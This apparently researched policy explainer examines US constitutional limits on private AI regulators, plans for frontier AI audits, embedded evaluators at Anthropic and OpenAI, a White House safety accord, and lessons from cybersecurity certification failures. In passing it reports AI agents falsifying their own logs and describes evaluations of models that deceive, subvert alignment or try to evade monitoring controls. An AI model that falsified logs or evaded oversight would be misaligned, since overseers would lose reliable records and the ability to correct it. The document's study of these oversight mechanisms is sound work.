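The courts disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit on June 11 that the authority could investigate, search, fine and go to court "all without the FTC's say-so", and that the Constitution forbids this. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but he did not think that gave it enough control over the earlier steps. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton,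 found that the authority was subordinate to the FTC and lacked the final say over both rules and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025).

The Supreme Court may have to settle the matter. *Off to the Races* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reported in July that the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had asked the Court to hear their case and that the authority was also seeking review of its defeat. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold in the meantime. The Eighth Circuit sided with the authority in 2024, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider, and it had not ruled again by July.

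FINRA's constitutional position is stronger than the horseracing authority's. FBT Gibbons explains that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors, and that the FTC has no such powers over the authority. But FINRA has also partly lost a case in court. It tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington, DC, held that FINRA probably could not expel a member that way before the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion would put the firm out of business at once. The decision was preliminary, and the court let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

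Banning an AI developer's main product could be as serious for it as expulsion is for a brokerage. A court that followed the *Alpine* decision would probably not let a private body impose such a ban until a government agency had reviewed it. This creates the dilemma the Cato Institute describes, in which an SRO without government oversight may be exercising public power illegally, but government review of every important decision, which makes the SRO lawful, also brings the delays and procedures it was supposed to avoid.

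The dilemma is less severe for routine work. An agency could approve a standard once and let the SRO update the test questions under it. Private staff could also run tests and discuss the results with developers without an official's approval, since neither step forces anyone to do anything. Delay matters most when a dangerous model is already in use. Cato suggests that Congress set a deadline for the agency's review, decide in advance whether a developer could keep offering the model under temporary safeguards, and send appeals to one designated court.

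A short deadline would work only if the agency had its own experts. Officials who approved the SRO's decisions without examining them might satisfy a court for a while, but the SRO would then have the uncontrolled private power that the doctrine is meant to prevent.

### Can an SRO's board escape the president?

Thomas expects an AI SRO to be more independent than an agency because the president cannot remove the board of a private nonprofit. The horseracing litigation supports him. Opponents of the authority argued that its directors were government officers and that the president must therefore be able to control them. Duncan rejected the argument, even though he thought the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional.

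He relied on a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, was part of the government for constitutional purposes, although Congress called it a private company. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to pursue public goals, and the government permanently controlled the appointment of most of its directors. The horseracing authority, by contrast, chooses its own directors, and private individuals incorporated it before Congress passed the horseracing law.

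The other important precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to regulate auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. By law the board is a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its five members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), both sides accepted that the board was part of the government. The SEC could remove board members only for cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the board.

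The Court struck down the board members' protection from removal and left the rest of the law in place. The SEC can now fire them at will, and it removed the board's chairman in June 2021, a few months after Joe Biden became president. So a legally private board may have no more independence than the agency that appoints it.

Thomas's design is closer to the horseracing authority than to the accounting board, since the industry and the independent governors would choose new members. Starting from an existing industry group, as he proposed in April, would also help. But he suggests that Congress might name the first independent governors in the law, and he would give the supervising agency a veto over later ones. Neither is the same as permanent government control over appointments, but a challenger could use either as an argument. A selection committee outside the government would be a safer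 way to choose the first independent governors.

*Slaughter* creates a larger uncertainty. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. He was writing about agencies, but a fine costs a developer just as much when a private board imposes it, so a future court could focus more on what a board does than on who appoints it. Governors who could fine or suspend developers would then have a weak claim to protection from the president, and a court might remove either the protection or the powers.

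Thomas would let only the SRO's board remove its own members. That would protect them from politicians but make the SRO look less subordinate to the agency, which could put its enforcement powers at risk in the Fifth Circuit. The SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors is one of the features that distinguish FINRA from the horseracing authority. Letting the agency remove board members for serious misconduct might be a workable compromise, though no court has said that it would be enough.

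Even if Thomas is right on every legal point, the president would have a lot of influence over the results. A president who wanted an easier safety test could fire the head of the supervising agency and appoint someone willing to rewrite the SRO's rules. Thomas would make this harder by requiring public comment, written reasons and judicial review. The board would keep control over its staff, drafts and findings. This independence would be valuable, particularly if the law lets the board publish its findings without permission, but it is much less than the FTC was supposed to have before 2026.

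### Is a model license a limit on speech?

Licensing raises a different problem, because the First Amendment limits prior restraints, which are government restrictions on speech or publication imposed in advance. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Some of the justices would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country before allowing such a restraint.

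Mark and Scher think a law that made AI research secret would face something close to that standard. They expect courts to be more lenient with a licensing system for models, if courts consider it a restriction on speech at all. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the text a language model produces counts as speech.

Mark and Scher divide an AI system into parts. The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers read, discuss and teach them. It probably doesn't protect the model's weights, which instruct a machine and which no human can read. It probably does protect the model's output, either as the speech of the person using the model or as something other people have a right to read. A developer could reply that the weights exist only to produce that output, so restricting the weights restricts the output. Mark and Scher advise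 lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI a high level of protection.

If courts do treat a license as a restriction on speech, Mark and Scher expect them to require four safeguards. The law would have to set clear standards, and the regulator would have to decide promptly, allow the developer to go to court, and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. These safeguards come from cases on subjects such as parade permits and film censorship.

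The government would have to show why a model should not be released, whereas at the FDA the applicant bears the burden of proof. Tests for some of the gravest dangers are still too immature to provide that evidence. A regulator might still be able to refuse a license because a developer had not completed the required tests or had refused access. The government could prove those facts easily, and neither depends on the content of the model's output.

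A court might also decide that the four safeguards are unnecessary because the license is "content-neutral", meaning it does not depend on the subject or viewpoint of speech. Mark and Scher argue that tests for conduct, such as seeking power or scheming against a developer, could qualify as content-neutral. The government would then need to show only that the rule was substantially related to an important interest. They note that courts have often upheld controls on software because of what it does, including software for designing homemade guns.

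Tests for biological weapons are harder to defend this way because a rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a virus more deadly depends on the content of the answer. A court would probably uphold such a rule only if the government had a compelling reason and restricted little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think the reasoning in a 2010 Supreme Court case would also support restricting help with biological weapons. In that case, the Court let the government ban a human rights group from training designated terrorist organizations to resolve disputes peacefully, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. But they warn that some judges may consider a loss of human control over AI too speculative a risk.

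One cited example of real censorship is the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. An American regulator that refused to license a model because of its political answers would have little chance in court. This constitutional protection matters more now that the president can fire the regulator's leaders, since a vague standard such as "unreasonable risk" could hide a political motive. Clear standards would help developers expose such a motive.

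Laws that rely on disclosure avoid most of these problems but can run into others. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report on physical dangers and security failures. This requirement is easier to defend because it covers facts about a product rather than positions on a political controversy.

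Mark and Scher expect courts to require a new law from Congress before an existing agency can license frontier models, because judges now want Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic and political importance. If they are right, a president could not create a licensing system by telling the Commerce Department to reinterpret an old statute. The export controls of June 2026 rested on an existing law, but the department withdrew its order against Anthropic before any court ruled on whether that law covered it.

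### Who may do what

A government regulator that wants to fine a developer may also need a jury. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use its own hearings to impose fines for fraud, because the defendant had a right to a jury trial. Fines for false safety reports would resemble that case more closely than fines for skipping a test would. In *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch urged his colleagues to develop the jury right and other limits on agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), so fines could become harder to impose.

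| Function | Office that works for Congress | Private body | Agency under the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models | Yes | Yes, but an agency should issue any order that compels access | Yes |
| Advise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certify | Only if the certificate has no legal force | Yes if voluntary; if the law requires a certificate, an agency needs the final say | Yes |
| Fine | No | Disputed: the Sixth Circuit accepts the FTC's general supervision, while the Fifth wants more control before the private body acts | Yes, but perhaps only after a jury trial |
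| Block a release | No | Probably only after an agency has reviewed the decision | Yes, if Congress authorizes it, with clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court |

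## How would third-party auditing and certification of AI developers work?

A private auditor can examine a company that consents without having any government power, so third-party auditing avoids most of the constitutional problems of private enforcement. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both arranged for outside evaluators to work in their offices without waiting for Congress to act.

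### From standard to certificate

Two international standards organizations publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI risks. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, a private American body, accredited the audit firm Schellman to check companies against it. Schellman audited Anthropic and issued it a certificate in January 2025. A bank that wants to use Claude can now rely on that certificate instead of doing its own examination of Anthropic. Cybersecurity has depended on private certificates like this for decades.

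Certification can fail at any stage. The standard may cover the wrong things, the accreditor may approve auditors who lack the necessary skills, and the auditor may miss what the company hides. Customers may also assume a certificate proves more than it does. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company organizes its work on AI risk, so a developer can meet the standard and still have a model that would help someone attack a power grid.

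Testing a model can answer a narrow question about danger, such as whether the model can write a working attack on a particular program. Auditors of the company check whether the developer runs the right tests, acts on bad results and protects its model weights, and their audit can cover models that are never released. A certifier uses the results of either to state formally that a model or a company meets a standard. The statement is useful to people who can't judge the evidence, but it leaves out the auditor's doubts. The evaluators now working with frontier developers publish long, mixed opinions instead of certificates, partly because no standard yet defines a safe frontier model.

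### A plan for frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The auditors would look at misuse, unintended behavior by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including its computers, its decision-making and the models it uses internally, because a model can pass its tests even when the company is careless.

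The plan grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers know how much confidence to place in a conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly a particular system | Best existing practice; the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
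| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that can rule out serious deception by the company | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer says that its monitoring catches 95% of its models' attempts to get around controls. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might read the developer's report and try out the monitor. With more access, the auditor could choose the test cases, read internal logs and interview the engineers who handle the alerts. At the top of the scale, the auditor would also need to know that the logs were complete and that the company was not running another model without the auditor's knowledge. The higher levels are meant to remove the kind of trust that SEC examiners showed when they accepted Bernard Madoff's own records.

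Even AAL-4 is defined by whether the company could deceive the auditor, so an audit at that level might not catch a model that falsified its own logs, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might need access to staff, the model's internal workings, training records, the allocation of computing power and minutes of safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or by having an AI system summarize it for them. The summary is risky if the developer supplies the AI system, because the auditor would then depend on the product under audit.

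To keep auditors independent, the plan would require disclosure of all financial ties between auditor and company. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The plan also calls for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Auditors could choose their own methods and widen the audit if they found something worrying. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

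Auditors would attach conditions to their conclusions, which would expire when those conditions no longer held. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days. They propose combining periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, with automatic monitoring and a fresh review after a major release or incident.

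The auditors would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation program and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The nonprofit would be modeled on the accounting board that Congress created after Enron. The government would have final approval of its standards, which should help if they are challenged in court. The plan would not generally require developers to be audited. It would encourage audits through government purchasing rules and clearer insurance coverage, which would have little influence on a developer that can do without government contracts and insurance.

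The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organizations that evaluate frontier models and would gain work from such a system. Their experience with evaluations makes their account of the practical problems more useful, but a government adopting the plan should let someone else set the rules on auditors' conflicts of interest.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). An auditor needs a clear claim to check, and she points out that developers do not make standardized claims about the danger of losing control of AI. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, since training may have taught it to do well on the tests. An accountant can confirm that a company has the cash it reports, but an AI auditor asked to confirm that a model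 is under control is mostly giving an expert opinion. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish the evidence so that other experts can disagree.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators and called on other frontier developers to do the same. The evaluators would have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trained them. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow.

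Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had started work. Anthropic gave the six-member team company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. The company cannot veto the team's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

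OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four organizations on narrower terms: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. The team will look for this behavior during training, in tests and in internal use, and ask whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception.

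| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Duration | Meant to be ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | No company veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
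| Right to describe limits | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. By December 4, Apollo Research had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Because Apollo kept its right to discuss the limits, outsiders can at least give the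 eventual findings less weight where those limits apply.

Payment is the least settled part of these arrangements. METR has traditionally declined fees from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models and computing power. In its October announcement, Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with that principle. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report on Claude could cost it sales. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.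 Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them.

An assessor can also have ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in 2025. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods, much as Brundage and colleagues recommended, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it.

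Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot make them leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR's team is too small and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR also has ties to the industry that are close enough that an accountant in its position might have to give up an audit. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them.

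Bank supervision has sometimes failed too. In 2012 about 65 federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted data on the unit's performance from its reports and that the examiners had not pressed for it. Six people at Anthropic, which has thousands of employees, could miss much more, even if the company never tried to hide anything.

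### What METR found

METR's published findings are the best evidence so far of what this kind of access can achieve. The findings have often been awkward for Anthropic, which suggests that social ties have not stopped METR from publishing them.

METR began with a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

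In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR had access to the survey data and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that no reader of the public report would have noticed. The survey was also small, and its questions were too coarse. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests and later experience with the model supported it.

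METR's agreement was still only limited reassurance. It depended on evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do research by itself in key fields, so it did not apply to more capable models. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

A company can give an outside evaluator access to evidence that it keeps from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

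METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for most of the speedup. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the statement, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was literally consistent with Anthropic's estimate but left readers with the wrong impression, which only someone who had seen the private version could correct.

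In November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company would not give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Brundage and colleagues had suggested sharing full reports with a company's board and, in some cases, its regulator. A regulator could check the evidence without handing it to competitors, but would need the legal power to demand the evidence.

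### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump describes as "morally binding", on September 29. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it calls for internal controls, independent evaluations and oversight by company boards. It also encourages the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards together.

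The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton with three other officials as vice chairs, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February, for deciding how the government should handle AI. One vice chair, Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, but did not set out a penalty.

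The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to "monitor model safety", in the White House's words (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each must also announce a plan for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

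The commitments include very little detail about the audit itself. Each company chooses its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The controls are meant to monitor models in "critical areas", but Faisal points out that nobody has defined these. The accord sets no minimum level of access, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's limited pilot plausibly satisfies the accord. The December commitments do not require the auditor to publish anything.

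A company that hires no auditor breaks a promise to the president and may lose his goodwill, which could matter if it needs export licenses or government contracts. The Federal Trade Commission might also argue that the company deceived its customers, as it has argued against companies that broke privacy promises. But the accord itself has no penalty, and it is hard to predict how a president would react.

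Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Vinh Nguyen makes a similar criticism in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He expects the companies to measure whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical skills are, and how well they can control it. He thinks they would be less likely to test whether a model can piece together classified information or leak personal data.

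Nguyen would have a national laboratory or similar center help decide what to measure, and would let civil society groups nominate an organization to represent the public. If the companies rejected that organization's advice, it could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer. This would be an improvement, but the six companies would still be in charge of the standard because the advisers could only complain. One could argue that the companies know the most about their models and that an imperfect audit in January is better than a perfect one in 2029, but this argument would be more convincing if the companies had to publish what they asked their auditors to check.

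### Licensed verifiers in California and Europe

A government can also license private auditors and give developers a reason to use them. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally had the state attorney general license the auditors. Private bodies would submit plans for judging the safety of AI models, and developers could volunteer for certification. A certified developer would gain a legal defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year. The evaluators in the FRONTIER Act are similar, but the largest developers would have to hire one.

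If a developer had a 2% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, and the legal defense from a certificate cut that chance to 1%, the certificate would save it an average of $10 million a year, enough to pay for a thorough inspection. But the developer would get the same protection from a lenient verifier as from a strict one, so verifiers competing for clients would have a reason to be lenient. People injured by a developer with a bad certificate might then lose cases they should have won. The attorney general could revoke a lax verifier's license, but recognizing that it was lax would require some of the expertise the state was hoping verifiers would provide.

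The European Union has decades of experience with a similar system. For riskier products, such as heart valves and lifts, a manufacturer must get a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it.

In the system's worst known failure, the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of a French breast implant manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse, which was secretly filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the company's business records or the implants. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified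 bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act on signs of trouble. A Paris appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality-control system, as Schellman did with Anthropic's risk-management system. A dishonest manufacturer could make that system look good on the days auditors visited. The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. An AI auditor would need an equivalent power, such as the right to pull logs on any day it chooses.

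The EU's AI Act gives notified bodies a small role. They will assess some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, as well as AI in products that already need a certificate, such as many medical devices. If a biometric system is meant for the police or immigration authorities, a public authority must assess it instead. Developers can assess most other high-risk systems themselves. No notified body checks frontier models as such, because the Act gives that work to the Commission's AI Office.

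Tightening the rules for notified bodies also created a shortage of them. When stricter requirements for medical devices took effect in 2021, only about 20 bodies were approved to certify devices under them, and certification often took more than a year. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028 so that hospitals would not run out of those devices. AI has far fewer experienced auditors, and one of them, METR, is already working with two of the six companies that have to hire an auditor by the end of December.

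## What has cybersecurity auditing shown about private certification?

AI developers are only starting to hire outside auditors, but companies have paid assessors to check their cybersecurity for more than twenty years. These cybersecurity schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the assessor.

| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who picks and pays the assessor | What the assessor examines | How long approval lasts | Who can end it |
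|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS (card payments) | A council that the card companies founded | The retailer or payment processor | Systems that handle card data | One year, with scans every three months | Card companies and banks |
| SOC 2 (online services) | The US accountants' professional institute | The service provider | The provider's own controls, against general criteria | No fixed term; customers usually want a report from the past year | The accounting firm, by withdrawing its report |
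| FedRAMP (cloud services for US agencies) | FedRAMP, using a federal catalog of controls | The cloud provider | The whole cloud service | No fixed term, but with monthly scans and a yearly assessment | The agency that authorized the service, or FedRAMP |
| CMMC Level 2 with an outside assessor (US defense; suspended) | NIST | The defense contractor | 110 security requirements | Three years, with a yearly affirmation | The Pentagon, if its own assessment contradicts the certificate |
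| Cyber Essentials (UK) | The National Cyber Security Centre | The applicant | Five basic controls | One year | The company that runs the scheme |

### Card payments

In 2006 Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded a council to maintain the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of rules for anyone who handles card numbers. The card companies enforce the rules through contracts with retailers' banks, which bind the retailers by contract in turn and can pass on any fines. A large retailer normally hires an assessor from the council's approved list each year. The assessor interviews staff, inspects a sample of systems and reports on whether the retailer meets each requirement. Most small shops assess themselves with a questionnaire.

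An approved assessor passed Heartland Payment Systems, a large American card processor, in April 2008. Intruders had been inside its corporate network since late 2007, when they entered through a flaw in an old web form. In May 2008 they reached the separate payment network and began copying card numbers. Heartland announced the theft in January 2009, after Visa and Mastercard had noticed suspicious transactions. US prosecutors later put the loss at more than 130 million card numbers.

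Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant processors in March 2009 and restored it within about two months, after a new assessment. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, complained that the assessors had let the company down. A Visa executive took the opposite view that March, saying that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

Visa's claim may well have been true, but it is of little use to customers. PCI DSS has hundreds of detailed requirements, so an investigator examining a company after a break-in will nearly always find one that it had missed. Customers have to decide whether to trust the company before any break-in, when all they have is the certificate.

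The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Two months later, attackers got into its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They installed software on checkout terminals and took about 40 million card numbers between November 27 and December 15. Target had recently bought a system for detecting this kind of attack, and it raised alarms on November 30 and December 2. According to a 2014 report by Senate Commerce Committee staff, Target appears not to have responded to the alarms.

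An assessor can confirm that a company has installed an alarm and written a procedure for responding to it, but can less easily find out whether staff will follow that procedure on a busy weekend before Christmas. AI developers rely on similar alarms to catch agents that try to evade controls. An AI auditor could learn more by staging an attack in an ordinary week, without warning the staff who handle the alarms, than by reading the procedure.

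### What a yearly check misses

Verizon, which assesses companies against the payment card industry's security standard (PCI DSS), reported in 2015 that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant when it rechecked them less than a year after they had passed. Some had probably lapsed in minor ways, such as reviewing a log late, but customers who relied on the certificate could not tell these lapses from serious security gaps.

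Verizon's figure allows a rough estimate of how much compliance would improve if checks were more frequent. Suppose that 28.6% of companies are still compliant after 12 months, that they lapse at a constant rate, and that every check restores full compliance. The rate, *r*, is then about 0.104 a month, so roughly one in ten of the companies still compliant lapses each month. If checks are *T* months apart, companies are compliant, on average, for a fraction (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *rT* of the time.

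| Time between checks | Average share of the time a company is compliant |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 57% |
| 3 months | 86% |
| 1 month | 95% |

On these assumptions, moving from yearly to quarterly checks would achieve most of the possible improvement. The estimate is generous to the assessors because it assumes they find every lapse, and Heartland's assessors did not.

Frontier AI changes faster than a shop's payment system. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards about three weeks after releasing it, so a certificate for the original safeguards would have been out of date by then. Checks on a fixed schedule would work badly even if they were frequent. It would make more sense for a certificate to lapse whenever the developer changes the model or its main safeguards. Automated tests could renew it quickly after small changes.

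The Pentagon's contracting rule treats a certification as "current" only if there have been no changes in compliance (Federal Register, 2025). But for most of the three years between assessments, the Pentagon would depend on the contractor to report a change. Under a similar rule for AI, developers would also have to report their own changes.

### Accountants' reports and the Delve allegations

Businesses that store other companies' data often have to show customers a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria, which always cover security and can also cover areas such as privacy. The business describes its system and lists the controls it uses to meet the criteria. An accounting firm then tests the controls on a sample of cases. For example, it might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check whether the business closed their accounts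 on time.

A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on how well the business designed its controls, as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, so it is harder to pass by fixing problems for a single day. Neither is strictly a certificate, and the accountant can describe exceptions or give an unfavorable opinion. Careful customers read these findings, but many only want to know that a report exists. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, meeting standards like SOC 2 can decide whether a company wins a contract with a large business or a government.

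That demand created a market for faster certification. Delve, a startup founded in 2023, offered to use AI agents to get companies through the process in days. One of its founders told Inc. in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers. In March an anonymous writer accused the company of fraud, alleging in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) that it invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that the auditors approved whatever it sent them. If this is true, the accountants never did the independent testing that is the main reason to want a SOC 2 report.

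These are still allegations. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, treated them as unproven but warned that companies relying on flawed reports could face legal consequences themselves. Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, asked it to leave around April 3, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026). That request doesn't show that these allegations are true, because by then Delve also faced a separate accusation of passing off another startup's software as its own.

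Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports answer to state licensing boards, and other accountants periodically review their work. Yet the accusation came from an anonymous blog. A reviewer who sees only finished paperwork may miss a well-made fake, particularly now that AI can produce screenshots, logs and meeting notes in bulk. Auditors of AI developers should expect the same problem and collect evidence directly from the systems that generate it. They might also ask a few randomly chosen employees whether the meetings recorded in the minutes took place.

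### Government approval of cloud services

FedRAMP, which began in 2011, follows a private assessment with a government decision. A cloud provider that wants federal customers hires an accredited assessor, who tests the service and lists its weaknesses. An official at a federal agency reads the results and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse the evidence. After approval, the provider sends monthly scan results, and an assessor reassesses the service every year.

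This is close to what the MONITOR Act proposes for AI, with private testers and a government decision. It has two advantages over PCI DSS and SOC 2. The official can refuse a service that technically meets the requirements, and monthly scans catch some of the problems that a yearly visit would miss.

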